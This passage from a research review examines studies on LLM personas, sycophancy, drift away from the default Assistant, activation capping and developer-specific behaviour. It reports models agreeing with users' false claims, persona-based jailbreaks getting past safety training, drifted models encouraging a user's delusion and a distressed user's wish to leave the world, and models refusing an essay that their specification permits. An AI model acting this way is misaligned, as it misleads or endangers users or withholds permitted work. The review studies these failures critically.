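The classifier's errors suggest another explanation, that the large shift between stories may have hidden the smaller differences between personas. In four of the six tests, it labelled between 71% and 97% of the sessions as the conversational persona. After the researchers subtracted each game's average, some personas did carry over. The conversational persona's profiles in different games had an average correlation of 0.80 on Llama, but only 0.22 on GPT-4o.

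Personas seemed to carry over better when the description named something the agent could do. The conversational persona was originally described as preferring "learning through conversation and discussion". When the description was rewritten to value "collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making", the correlation on GPT-4o fell from 0.22 to 0.01. The new wording is also much harder to understand, so the loss of concrete words may not be the only cause. Rewriting a second persona, described as wanting to examine every source once, reduced its correlation from 0.86 to 0.37. The 0.86 is puzzling because the same persona scored about zero on GPT-4o in the main experiment.

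Direct orders changed behaviour more reliably, but they didn't cancel the effect of the story. When GPT-4o was told in the prompt to use one kind of action at least 60% of the time, that kind became more common in eight of the nine combinations of order and game. Its share still varied by 17 to 27 percentage points between games, compared with 13 to 33 points without the order.

### Can a persona make a model less honest?

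Most users would care more if a cheerful persona made an agent agree with their mistakes than if it changed whether the agent read a document or asked a colleague, provided it found the answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Alignment Floor*, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Amazon's Nova Lite. They compared seven conditions: no persona, five personas that were each high in one Big Five trait, and a "Skeptic" who questions assumptions and prefers correctness to politeness. The five kinds of task, including reasoning and finding bugs, had 20 items each. Two other prompting methods, added for comparison, brought the total to 1,800 runs.

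In the sycophancy task, a user confidently stated something false, and the model either corrected the user or agreed. The table shows how often it agreed.

| Persona | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Nova Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 30% |
| Openness | 15% | 45% |
| Conscientiousness | 15% | 40% |
| Extraversion | 15% | 50% |
| Agreeableness | 15% | 35% |
| Neuroticism | 20% | 45% |
| Skeptic | 15% | 5% |

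Assigned personas moved Claude's answers to a short personality questionnaire in the intended direction for four of the five traits, and Claude refused the questionnaire under the neurotic persona. Its sycophancy hardly changed, which fits Han and colleagues' results for assigned personas.

Zhang and colleagues use the term "alignment floor" for the minimum level of alignment that a model keeps whatever its persona. To measure it, they subtract a model's lowest sycophancy rate from its highest, which gives 5 points for Claude and 45 for Nova. They consider a model safe to customise if the difference is below 10 points. But the difference only measures how much a model's sycophancy varies between personas, so a model that always agreed with false claims would get a perfect score of zero. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), a study of sycophancy in 13 models playing characters, reports a sycophancy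 rate of 100% for Qwen 3 0.6B. A model that varies less can also be more sycophantic than one that varies more. Nova with the Skeptic persona agreed with 1 of the 20 false claims, while Claude agreed with 3 under nearly every persona, although chance could easily produce a gap that small.

With 20 answers per condition, most of the comparisons are weak. The published p-values are 0.17 for the increase under the extravert persona and 0.046 for the decrease under the Skeptic, but both match a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about 0.33 and 0.09. Zhang and colleagues put more weight on the finding that all five trait personas made Nova more sycophantic, which they say would happen by chance 3% of the time. However, they compared all five with the same 20 control answers, so an unusually low control result would make every persona look harmful. The gap between Nova's lowest and highest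 rates, 1 of 20 and 10 of 20, is less likely to be due to chance. The 10-point limit is too strict for so few answers. If a model gave sycophantic answers 35% of the time whatever its persona, and each answer was independent, its highest and lowest rates would differ by nearly 30 points on average.

The paper attributes Claude's steadiness to stronger alignment training but doesn't measure the strength of that training separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is probably also larger and more capable than Nova Lite, and a model that knows a claim is false may correct it whatever persona it is given. Comparing two models isn't enough to tell whether alignment training or capability explains the difference.

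The effect of a persona varies between models. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, more agreeable characters were more sycophantic on nine of the 13 models, but on GPT-OSS-20B the correlation between agreeableness and sycophancy was −0.48. Most models were less sycophantic when playing a character than with no persona, the opposite of the trait personas' effect on Nova.

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) helps to explain why a persona can have a strong effect in one test and almost none in another. It separates the position a model takes from how far a user can move that position. An assigned political persona explained 21% to 25% of the variation in position in three of five models, but no more than 1.3% of the variation in how far any of the five shifted towards the user. A prompt can therefore give a model a political position with little effect on how readily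 the model yields to the user.

### Personas in trust games

A persona can influence what a model does in a game as well as what it says. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) gave 20 personas to four small open models. Each played 15 rounds against GPT-4.1 mini, with a short conversation in Portuguese before every decision. Splitting and stealing had the same payoffs as cooperating and defecting in the prisoner's dilemma.

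Both players chose to split in about 74% of the 2,400 rounds. Two of the models, phi4 and Ministral 3B, split in every round of most sessions, so their personas made little difference, while two Gemma models varied more. Trusting and dutiful characters cooperated most, and self-interested characters stole more often, as their descriptions would suggest. The group that Leon and colleagues label "analytical" split least often, but it contains only two characters, one of them a risk-loving gambler. Each character played just one session per model and temperature setting, and GPT-4.1 mini's tendency to split may have led the other models to split more.

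A persona can also have the opposite of its intended effect. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compared cooperative and selfish personas on five models in a repeated game. Qwen and Grok cooperated substantially more when the prompt told them to be selfish, whatever the size of the payoffs. Claude and Gemini did so only when the payoffs were fractions of a point. Testing a selfish persona on Claude with ordinary payoffs would therefore tell a developer little about the persona's effect on Grok.

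The story in the prompt also affects behaviour in some games. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026), a reanalysis of published results for three models and four games, estimates that models cooperate about 31 percentage points more when the prompt describes sharing between friends than when it describes business. But in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), presenting a game about contributing to a shared fund as a community project had little effect. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters contributed 18.8 of its 20 tokens, compared with 18.7 in the original version, and o1-mini contributed somewhat more but still tended to defect. The community-project version had only one run. The results may differ because "friends" and "business" suggest how the other player will behave, while a game about a shared fund already resembles a community project.

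### Moving a written identity to another model

Some agents have a persona that lasts longer than one conversation. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a harness for personal assistants that keeps an agent's role, style and permanent constraints in one file and its accumulated knowledge in another. OpenClaw, the harness in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), also uses separate files for persona, memory and operating rules. The files have an effect only if the harness keeps supplying them. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026), an agent that received its persona only on the first turn later identified itself as Claude, although it still remembered having had the persona.

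When a developer withdraws a model or a cheaper one appears, operators load the same files onto a new model and may expect the same agent. Kang, Hsu and colleagues tested this expectation in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), using GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They wrote a persona for a workplace assistant that treats rules as non-negotiable, and memories of three occasions when it had refused to cut corners. The agent first said how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. It then chose an option in a workplace scenario and responded when that choice was challenged. Another model judged whether the final choice followed the rules.

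There were 96 cases from 12 regulated fields, and each model went through them five times in each of four conditions, for 5,760 runs in all:

- Baseline: the agent had the persona and memories.
- Reload: the agent had the same files in a new session, which shows how much results vary without any change of model.
- Naked: the agent had neither file, but the prompt still contained the role and rules for each scenario.
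- Anchored: the agent had the files and a note saying that its infrastructure had changed but its identity had not.

| Model | Followed the rules without the files | Followed the rules with the files |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.0% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 93.3% | 94.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.2% | 97.1% |

Only Gemma's improvement is statistically significant. Gemma followed the rules least often without the files and most often with them, so adding the same text reversed the order of the models. The gap between the highest and lowest rates was 2.8 points without the files and 3.3 with them, so the files did not make the models more alike. Reloading the files on the same model changed its rate by less than a point, and the anchoring note had no significant effect.

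GLM and DeepSeek differed by only 0.7 points with the files, but they were just as close without the files, so their similarity probably comes from the models themselves. Kang and colleagues still count the result with the files as a case where the agent's identity survived the move.

On every model, however, the agent expressed a strong commitment to the rules in every run before it saw the scenario, even without files. An operator who checked a new model only by asking about its principles would have noticed no difference. The effects on behaviour may be small partly because every prompt already contained the rules, so GLM could improve by only 6 points. Harder cases might show larger effects.

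These memories were also invented, whereas a working agent writes its own. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) studied memories that agents had written while chatting on simulated social platforms. The agents had different personas but all ran on the same Qwen model. The researchers gave one strongly authoritarian agent's memories to 20 other agents, which kept their own personas. In a separate test, they gave the 20 agents its persona and left their memories unchanged. On 105 personality measures, either change moved an agent about 60% of the way towards the authoritarian one, and the memories had slightly more effect.

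Personality measures may not predict conduct, but Alisch and colleagues also observed behaviour directly. They swapped two agents' memories and current conversations, then restarted the simulated world. From its next turn, each agent behaved like the other, whatever its persona file said. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the memories from that of the unfinished conversation. The memories may also act as a second description of the persona, since an authoritarian agent writes them from an authoritarian point of view. All 20 pairs included the same authoritarian agent, and a milder character's memories and conversation might have less effect. Still, an operator who checks only the persona file could miss much of what determines an agent's behaviour.

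### Is the prompt or the model more important?

Some studies vary both the persona and the model to compare their effects directly. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026), agents running on five open models wrote posts and comments on a simulated social network. Their personas came from real agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and each persona was run on different models in turn. Posts by agents on GPT-OSS-20B attracted 1.42 times their proportional share of comments, and posts by agents on Magistral Small attracted the fewest.

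The table compares these results with the investigation games and with *Stable Personas*, in which observers rated how strongly an assigned character showed in conversation.

| Behaviour | Share explained by the prompt | Share explained by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Reading in the investigation games, averages only | 93% (story) | 7% |
| Strength of an assigned character | 89.5% (persona) | 2.6% |
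| Comments per post, two models in the network | 8.6% (persona) | 10.2% |
| Comments per post, four models in the network | 5.6% (persona) | 31.7% |

These percentages depend on which prompts and models the researchers chose. *Stable Personas* compared pronounced characters with one another and with no character, so the persona was bound to matter. If Wang and colleagues had added a persona who refuses to read, their persona effect would have grown. Every four-model network included both the most popular model, GPT-OSS, and the least popular, Magistral, but many two-model networks did not, which may explain part of the rise from 10.2% to 31.7%. The figures for comments include variation between runs, but those for reading do not.

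How much the prompt decides also depends on the behaviour being measured. The number of comments a post attracts depends on writing style, which a persona only partly changes. Roytburg and Ippolito trained one classifier to recognise the model from a single post or comment, and another to recognise the persona. The first was right 92% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing, and the second 33% of the time, compared with 2.3% by guessing. Both the model and the persona therefore clearly affected the text, and the model was still recognisable with personas the classifier had never seen.

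In these experiments, ordinary prompts easily changed an agent's expressed character, its political position and the sources it consulted. They affected cooperation less reliably, and the same persona could push two models in opposite directions. They had the least effect on how far a user could move a model's political position, and on rule-following in two of the three models that Kang and colleagues tested. Sycophancy about facts is hard to rank because it stayed almost constant on Claude but varied widely on Nova. None of these prompts was a deliberate attempt to break a model's training, so even the steadiest results are weak evidence of how agents would respond to hostile prompting.

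## Does the default character hold through a long interaction?

An agent's character may also change without anyone prompting it to. Drift is gradual movement away from a model's initial behaviour during a long interaction, and it was first studied in models with assigned personas. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Li and colleagues found in 2024 that Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. In *LLM Agents in Interaction* (2024), Frisch and Giulianelli gave GPT-3.5 agents either a "creative" or an "analytical" personality and had them write stories. A classifier could tell the two groups apart by their choice of words 98.5% of the time, but only 66% of the time when each agent had first read a story by an agent of the other type.

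The default persona might hold better, because alignment training is supposed to build it into the weights. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Assistant Axis* by measuring the persona inside the model.

### Finding the Assistant among 275 characters

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. Lu and colleagues studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, three open models whose activations anyone can read. They built on persona vectors, which are directions in the activations that correspond to single traits, but studied whole characters.

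1. With the help of Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers listed 275 roles, from reviewer and consultant to ghost and trickster, and wrote five system prompts for each.
2. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. It also answered the same questions as itself, with a neutral prompt or none.
3. Another language model judged how fully each answer played its role. The researchers discarded answers that didn't play it at all and averaged the activations over the rest, to get a "role vector".
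4. They used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the role vectors differ most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining differences, and so on.
5. Finally, they located the model's average default answer along the same directions.

The leading direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to sober ones, such as evaluators and consultants. Roles had similar positions along it in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The default Assistant was almost at the sober end. When each direction is scaled so that its two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the Assistant was 0.03 from the end of this direction and at least 0.27 from either end of the next nine.

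Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis more simply, as the difference between the average default activations and the average for fully played roles. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction $v$. For activations $h$, the position on the axis is the projection

$$p = h \cdot v = \sum_i h_i v_i$$

A low $p$ means the activations look less like the default Assistant's and more like an average role's, but it doesn't show which role.

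Subtracting one average from another always produces a direction, so every model has an Assistant Axis in this sense. The finding is that this axis is close to the leading direction, the one along which roles vary most. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model. The result doesn't extend to the older Llama 3.1 70B, whose leading direction did not clearly separate the Assistant from other roles. It may also depend on the list of roles, because if the list has many ghosts and oracles, the leading direction will probably be a contrast between fantasy and office work.

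### Conversations that move a model away

To measure drift, Lu and colleagues had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play the user in conversations with three models. Each simulated user had 100 conversations per area with each tested model, of up to 15 turns, in four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The tested models stayed near the Assistant in coding and writing, though Gemma moved somewhat when helping with writing. All three moved well away in the other two areas, whichever model played the user. Llama moved furthest in the philosophical discussions.

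Individual messages showed the same pattern. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept a model near the Assistant. Messages moved it away when they revealed emotional distress, asked for a particular literary voice, or pressed the model to describe its own experience.

Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message. The content of a user's message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the next reply, but only 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. If they are right, much of the "drift" happens because the conversation becomes more personal or stranger, and a change of subject should reverse it. In one conversation, a prompt made Qwen play a broker of inside information, and it answered a series of unethical requests. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its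 activations returned to the normal range, and in half of the repeated runs it refused to help obtain a fake passport.

However, the researchers did not test whether the previous position predicts the next one as well as the message does. Successive messages also tend to resemble each other, so some of the movement could still build up over a conversation.

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) reports both patterns in much smaller models. When users expressed strong emotion, the default Assistant sometimes became bizarre and theatrical. Gemma 3 4B changed immediately, and Llama 3.1 8B changed gradually over several turns.

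### Does distance from the Assistant lead to harm?

Lu and colleagues also tested whether models far from the Assistant are more likely to give harmful answers. In the first turn, the model played one of the 275 roles and answered one of ten unrelated questions. In the second, the user asked for something harmful, such as advice on a ransomware attack. The researchers combined each of the 2,750 openings with 440 harmful requests.

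The further the first answer was from the Assistant, the more often the model gave a harmful answer to the second question. The correlation had a magnitude between 0.39 and 0.52, so position explains about 15% to 27% of the variation between openings. The role also matters, since a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though both were about equally far from the Assistant. Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers, so closeness to the Assistant is better evidence that a model will answer safely than distance is that it will answer harmfully.

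This correlation doesn't show that distance causes harm, because an instruction to play a demon changes both. It also comes from assigned roles, and the evidence of harm after natural drift is limited to individual conversations. In one, a user came to believe they were developing a new theory of AI consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried, and Qwen called them "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Llama gradually presented itself as a distressed user's special companion, then endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. The projection fell during both conversations.

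### Activation capping

If movement away from the Assistant causes such replies, preventing the movement should reduce them. Lu and colleagues did this with activation capping, which adjusts the activations while the model generates text:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

$\tau$ is the lowest projection the method allows. If $\tau$ is 10 and a token's projection is 4, the method adds $6v$, which raises the projection to 10 and leaves activity in other directions the same. If the projection is 13, the method changes nothing.

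The researchers set $\tau$ at about the average projection of the default Assistant, and capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They then tried 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, which assign the model a harmful character to get round its safety training. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%. Without capping, such prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so roughly a quarter to a third would still succeed after a reduction of that size.

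Capping didn't lower overall performance on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. However, the researchers used the same jailbreaks and tests to choose the best of many settings, so other prompts might show a smaller benefit or a larger drop in performance. None of the four tests measured fiction or role-play. Capped Qwen still accepted the role of information broker, but capping might make a model's fictional villains less convincing.

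### What the interventions show about cause

Capping and steering both change the activations directly, so they provide evidence about cause that a correlation can't. Steering adds a fixed multiple of $v$ to the activations. When Lu and colleagues steered models towards the Assistant, jailbreaks produced fewer harmful answers. Steering away from the Assistant slightly raised the already high rate of harmful answers. It also made the models more likely to take on another identity. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named its developer, but after steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Strong steering in this direction often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

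*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) confirmed the effect on harmful answers in Qwen, using a different jailbreak in nine languages. Without steering, Qwen gave clear, useful help with 51% of harmful requests. Steering it towards the Assistant lowered this to 23%, and steering it away raised it to 58%.

The direction therefore influences behaviour, but this doesn't prove that natural movement along it caused the harmful replies in ordinary conversations. Lu and colleagues came closest to showing this by replaying the troubling conversations with the same user messages and the cap switched on. Qwen no longer encouraged its user's delusion, and Llama recognised its user's distress and suggested contact with other people. This is good evidence that limiting the movement can prevent such replies, but it comes from only a few conversations,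 which the researchers also used to check their choice of cap.

A cap set for English may not suit other languages. Yoo and colleagues extracted the axis separately in 31 languages, including English. Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, while two English extractions had a similarity of 0.97. In all 30 other languages, the default Assistant's average projection was below the English threshold, so the cap would have changed even the model's normal state. The shortfall tended to be largest in languages with little text on the web.

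Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Assistant is closer to role-playing in those languages, which could help explain why jailbreaks succeed more often in them. But the language of a text also affects activations, so a low projection on the English axis doesn't necessarily mean a weaker Assistant. The choice of axis also had little effect on behaviour. Steering away from the Assistant along a language's own axis produced 2.1 percentage points more harmful answers than steering along the English one.

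### How loosely is the Assistant attached?

Lu and colleagues conclude that alignment training moves a model towards the Assistant but "only loosely tethers" it there. Their results show that ordinary conversations can move these three models a long way. But "loosely" implies a comparison, and they didn't compare models with more and less alignment training. Some of the movement may be intended, since developers want a model to play a character on request and to answer a distressed user differently from a programmer.

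Role-play may also leave more of the Assistant in place than a single projection suggests. Danilov and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's activations into features that are easier to interpret. When Gemma 3 4B played a janitor, a teacher, a robot or a dog, it kept many of the features associated with the Assistant and added others for immersion and the particular character. Characters in stories it wrote largely lacked these Assistant features. The researchers could strengthen certain features to bring the Assistant back, even after a persona had begun to speak. They tested only one small model and four simple personas.

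Alignment training may not have created the whole Assistant. Lu and colleagues took two models that had only been pre-trained and steered them along the Assistant axis. The models then wrote more often in the voice of helpful people, such as therapists and consultants. Alignment training seems to have built on these characters and added the idea of being an AI.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to the models most people use. Lu and colleagues tested models with 27 to 70 billion parameters, none of them frontier models, and switched off Qwen's reasoning mode. Three of the five researchers work at Anthropic, but the paper has no results for Claude. Outsiders can't read the activations of closed models, so they have to infer drift from the models' behaviour.

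### Long coding sessions

*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations on the record of a real programming session with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. At 12 points in the session, each model received the preceding record and then an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the usual Assistant. For comparison, the models also answered after an equal amount of meaningless filler text.

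On five questions about the model as a programmer, 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.83 points lower, while Claude Opus 4.1 hardly changed. Neither a model's developer nor whether it was built for reasoning predicted the size of the change.

The change also tended to appear early instead of building up. When Ding and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5 on 57 sessions from 29 donors, it was already present a tenth of the way through, then declined slightly. These tests used only a limited stretch of each session, which could hide a slow build-up, but repeating them with the full history gave the same pattern. Compaction, in which the harness shortens a long history to make room, didn't restore the original manner, and the average difference it made across 169 compactions was only 0.03 points.

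So this is hardly gradual drift. Records of unrelated sessions had a similar effect, which suggests that almost any real work changes how a model answers these questions. The result doesn't contradict Lu and colleagues' finding that coding keeps a model near the Assistant, because they measured replies during the work, while Ding and colleagues asked personal questions afterwards. The two changes may have different internal causes, since steering along the only direction Ding and colleagues tried did not restore the behavioural score.

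The change may also not be a loss of character. When asked for a preference, a model that answers "Python" scores lower than one that says it has none, but some developers might want the more direct answer. Models answered questions about their identity almost as before. The size of the change also depends on the judge. The main judge put Sonnet 5's average gap at 0.165 points, but judges from five model families disagreed about its direction, and their combined estimate was about 1% of the scale. They did agree that Haiku and GPT-5.5 changed more than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8.

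Another difficulty is that all 23 models read a record of Claude's work, so some may have imitated Claude. Nobody has yet tested how each of them changes over its own sessions.

The practical effects were mixed. After the real session, Anthropic's models more often broke an instruction to output a single command with no introduction, and several other models wrote much longer answers. When the models continued the programming task, they supplied more accurate arguments to their tools, probably because the record contained the relevant files and errors. A reminder of about 78 tokens brought the scores on the personal questions nearly back to the maximum. This recovery is less impressive because the reminder included a statement that the model had no aesthetic preferences, which is close to giving it the answer. On other formatting tasks, the reminder worked no better than one of similar structure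 that didn't mention the persona.

Newer models aren't consistently steadier. When Ding and colleagues extended the test in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 changed most, by 1.20 points, GPT-6 hardly changed, and Claude Fable 5.1 was in between. Most of the change appears early, so developers may not have to run an agent for hours to detect it. But a short test would miss slower effects of contact with other agents, such as those Akkil and colleagues suspected when Claude agents broke a few rules in their mixed town.

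## Do models from one developer share a behavioural signature?

If alignment training leaves lasting dispositions, and a developer trains all its models in similar ways, those models should behave more like each other than like other developers' models, even when they differ in size or age. This similarity would be the developer's behavioural signature. Researchers can look for one without knowing how the models were trained, because they only need to compare how the finished models behave.

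A behavioural signature shared by one developer's models is limited evidence that alignment training leaves lasting dispositions. The models also share training text, engineers and sometimes the same pre-trained model, so they could be alike for reasons unrelated to alignment. And because developers revise their methods, two generations could differ even if each round of training had a lasting effect.

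### Ranking developers with fill-in-the-blank scenarios

Bosnjakovic (2026), in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, looked for signatures in 18 models from six organisations. The models filled in blanks in scenarios of two to four sentences. One blank measured a tendency, such as deferring to a user who claims to be a chief executive. It offered five options, which Bosnjakovic had scored from 1 to 5 beforehand. The other blanks were decoys to hide the test's purpose from the model. Language models wrote the scenarios, and other language models rated their quality.

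The revised paper covers 18 tendencies, or dimensions. On 14 of them, one end of the scale is a defect, such as adopting a user's false belief. Others have no agreed right answer, as with opinions about economic inequality.

To find out whether the same developers did well throughout, Bosnjakovic ranked five of the six organisations on each dimension and calculated Kendall's W, which measures how far several rankings agree. W is 1 if every dimension puts the developers in the same order and 0 if their ranks balance out completely. For $m$ dimensions and $n$ developers,

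$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2(n^3 - n)}, \qquad S = \sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i - \bar{R})^2$$

where $R_i$ is the sum of developer $i$'s ranks and $\bar{R}$ is the average of those sums. On the 14 dimensions with a defect, the five sums were 23, 32, 39, 53 and 63. Their average is 42, so $S$ is 1,032 and $W$ is 0.527. The developer with the lowest sum had an average rank of 1.6, and the one with the highest had 4.5. On the dimensions without a right answer, W was only 0.289, which is not distinguishable from chance.

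The two figures do not establish that developers differ in their models' defects but not their opinions. The second figure comes from only three dimensions. Random rankings on $m$ dimensions produce an average W of $1/m$, which is 0.07 for 14 dimensions and 0.33 for three. With three dimensions and five developers, W would have to be above about 0.7 to be significant at the 5% level, so this test could easily miss a real difference in opinions. The first figure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the 14 dimensions overlap. Five are forms of sycophancy, and another, treating both sides of a one-sided issue as equal, is counted twice.

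A more serious problem is that W compares developers' average scores and doesn't measure whether one developer's models resemble each other. Even if the 18 models were sorted into groups at random, a group with a very weak model would rank badly on many dimensions, which would raise W. Meta's rank depends heavily on one such model, a Llama with 8 billion parameters. In a group of three or four, a model that scores one point away from the others moves the average by a quarter to a third of a point. That is about as large as the gaps between developers in an earlier version of the paper, where Google's models averaged 1.93 for deference to authority and Anthropic's averaged 1.59.

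Models from the same organisation, including those from Anthropic and Meta, differed from each other about as much as the organisations did. W can also miss a real signature. If all of one company's models were unusually resistant to flattery but unusually overconfident, its ranks would average out to the middle.

The earlier version, which compared four developers, also estimated how much of the variation in answers was between developers. For deference to authority, the developer accounted for 2.7% of the variation, the scenario for 41%, and everything else for 56%. Across the six dimensions with published figures, the developer's share ranged from 0.5% to 4%. The calculation had no separate term for the individual model, so one model's unusual answers could be mistaken for a trait shared by its developer's models.

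Several of these small differences had tiny p-values, but Bosnjakovic treated repeated answers from the same model as independent. A thousand answers from three of a company's models can measure those three precisely, but they are little help in predicting how a fourth would behave. The study also has a single author, who both designed the scales and interpreted the results. It is reasonable evidence that some developers' current models have fewer of these defects on average, but weak evidence for a lasting signature.

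### Is the ranking about alignment or ability?

General ability could produce the same pattern. A more capable model is more likely to recognise a false claim or a one-sided issue, so it should score better on most dimensions where one answer is wrong. Ability gives no such advantage on dimensions without a right answer. This would explain the difference between 0.527 and 0.289, although three dimensions are too few to confirm it. The small Llama's effect on Meta's rank also fits this explanation.

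Models that usually answer correctly will agree with each other whoever built them, so a knowledge test can hide similarities between models from the same developer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) grouped 15 models by how often they gave the same answers to multiple-choice questions. The strongest models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, formed a tight group, and Claude Opus was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet.

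Behaviour also varies with release date. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, added "right?" to the end of statements and measured the change in how often models endorsed them. This moved endorsement by up to 32 percentage points, making older models more likely to agree and newer ones less likely. If one company's old models are compared with another's new ones, a change across the industry could therefore look like a difference between companies.

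### Making models choose between values

Questions without a right answer reduce the influence of ability. To create such questions for *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". For each pair, a language model wrote a request that a chatbot could not answer without favouring one value over the other. It then wrote two more versions in which the user strongly favoured one of the values. In one example, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs, with no caveats. Removing failed attempts left more than 410,000 requests.

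Twelve models answered the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. To score the answers, Claude 4 Opus described seven possible responses for each value, from strongly opposing it (0) to strongly favouring it (6), then matched each answer to the nearest description. For each request, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the models' scores on each of the two values and used the larger one as the measure of disagreement.

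For the requests that divided the models most, they then had Claude 4 Opus list the values that distinguished each model's answer from the rest. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity. OpenAI's models stood out for efficiency and professional excellence, and Gemini and Grok for emotional depth. On many of the 26 value categories, models from one developer were clearly closer to each other than to other developers' models.

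This is better evidence for a signature than the rankings, because it compares several models from the same company across a range of sizes and ages. But the resemblance was far from complete. Even after removing similar requests, Zhang and colleagues found 20,790 on which the Claude models disagreed strongly with one another and 26,295 on which OpenAI's models did. GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini, disagreed strongly on 10,160. Individual models differed widely on business effectiveness and social equity, but there was no clear difference between developers.

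The method probably exaggerates the differences. The researchers chose requests on which models disagreed and asked what was distinctive about each answer, so the results are weak evidence of how the models behave on ordinary requests. Claude 4 Opus also judged its own answers and those of other Claude models, using values collected from Claude's conversations. The study included only one model each from Google and xAI, so it can't establish whether emotional depth is typical of Google's models or only of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

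### Do the models match their developers' documents?

If alignment training causes these differences, they should relate to what each developer asks for. OpenAI's Model Spec was the only detailed public specification when Zhang and colleagues did their study. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) explain that the Spec covers conflicting instructions, risky situations, honesty and style, and that OpenAI treats it as a "north star" and keeps adjusting its systems towards it. It is therefore not surprising if a model's behaviour differs from the document.

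The developers' stated aims match the observed values only loosely. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* emphasises customisability, transparency and intellectual freedom within limits that reduce harm. Efficiency, one of the values that set OpenAI's models apart, isn't among these commitments, though a model that does what users ask without moralising might well seem efficient. The concern with ethical responsibility in Anthropic's models fits the company's aim of training a harmless model. But a value that broad would fit almost any developer's stated aims, so the agreement is weak evidence that the training worked as intended.

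Zhang and colleagues tested OpenAI's models against the document more directly. Three language models judged by majority vote whether each answer complied. On a random sample of the requests, all five OpenAI models complied 76% of the time. On requests that divided those five models, the figure fell to 18%. The judges agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.42), often because they interpreted the same principle differently. For example, one answer was a home-school science plan that left out evolution. One judge accepted it because it contained no false statements, but another rejected it because the omission was misleading.

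In some cases the models agreed with each other but departed from the specification. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification tells models to present perspectives from any point on a range of opinion. Zhang and colleagues point to a similar example in the specification, where the model should write a tobacco company's business plan without moral comment. The shared refusal could come from another principle, older training data or pre-training. The models departed from the specification in different directions when a user asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. One OpenAI model stressed fairness and another stressed the market, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that both broke the principle of keeping an objective point of view. A common specification doesn't guarantee a common disposition, because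 the developer has to turn it into training examples and the model has to generalise from them.

### Family resemblance in games

Strategic games measure models' choices, so a similar writing style is less likely to be mistaken for similar behaviour. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including auctions, bargaining and the prisoner's dilemma. The models were similarly good at competing and coordinating, but their cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso concludes that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size, reasoning ability or generation does.

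The developers' cooperation rates overlap a good deal, though. Anthropic's models cooperated between 39% and 72% of the time, Google's between 8% and 57%, and OpenAI's between 2% and 54%. Cooperation fell across generations of OpenAI's small models and rose across Google's, so neither company had a stable rate.

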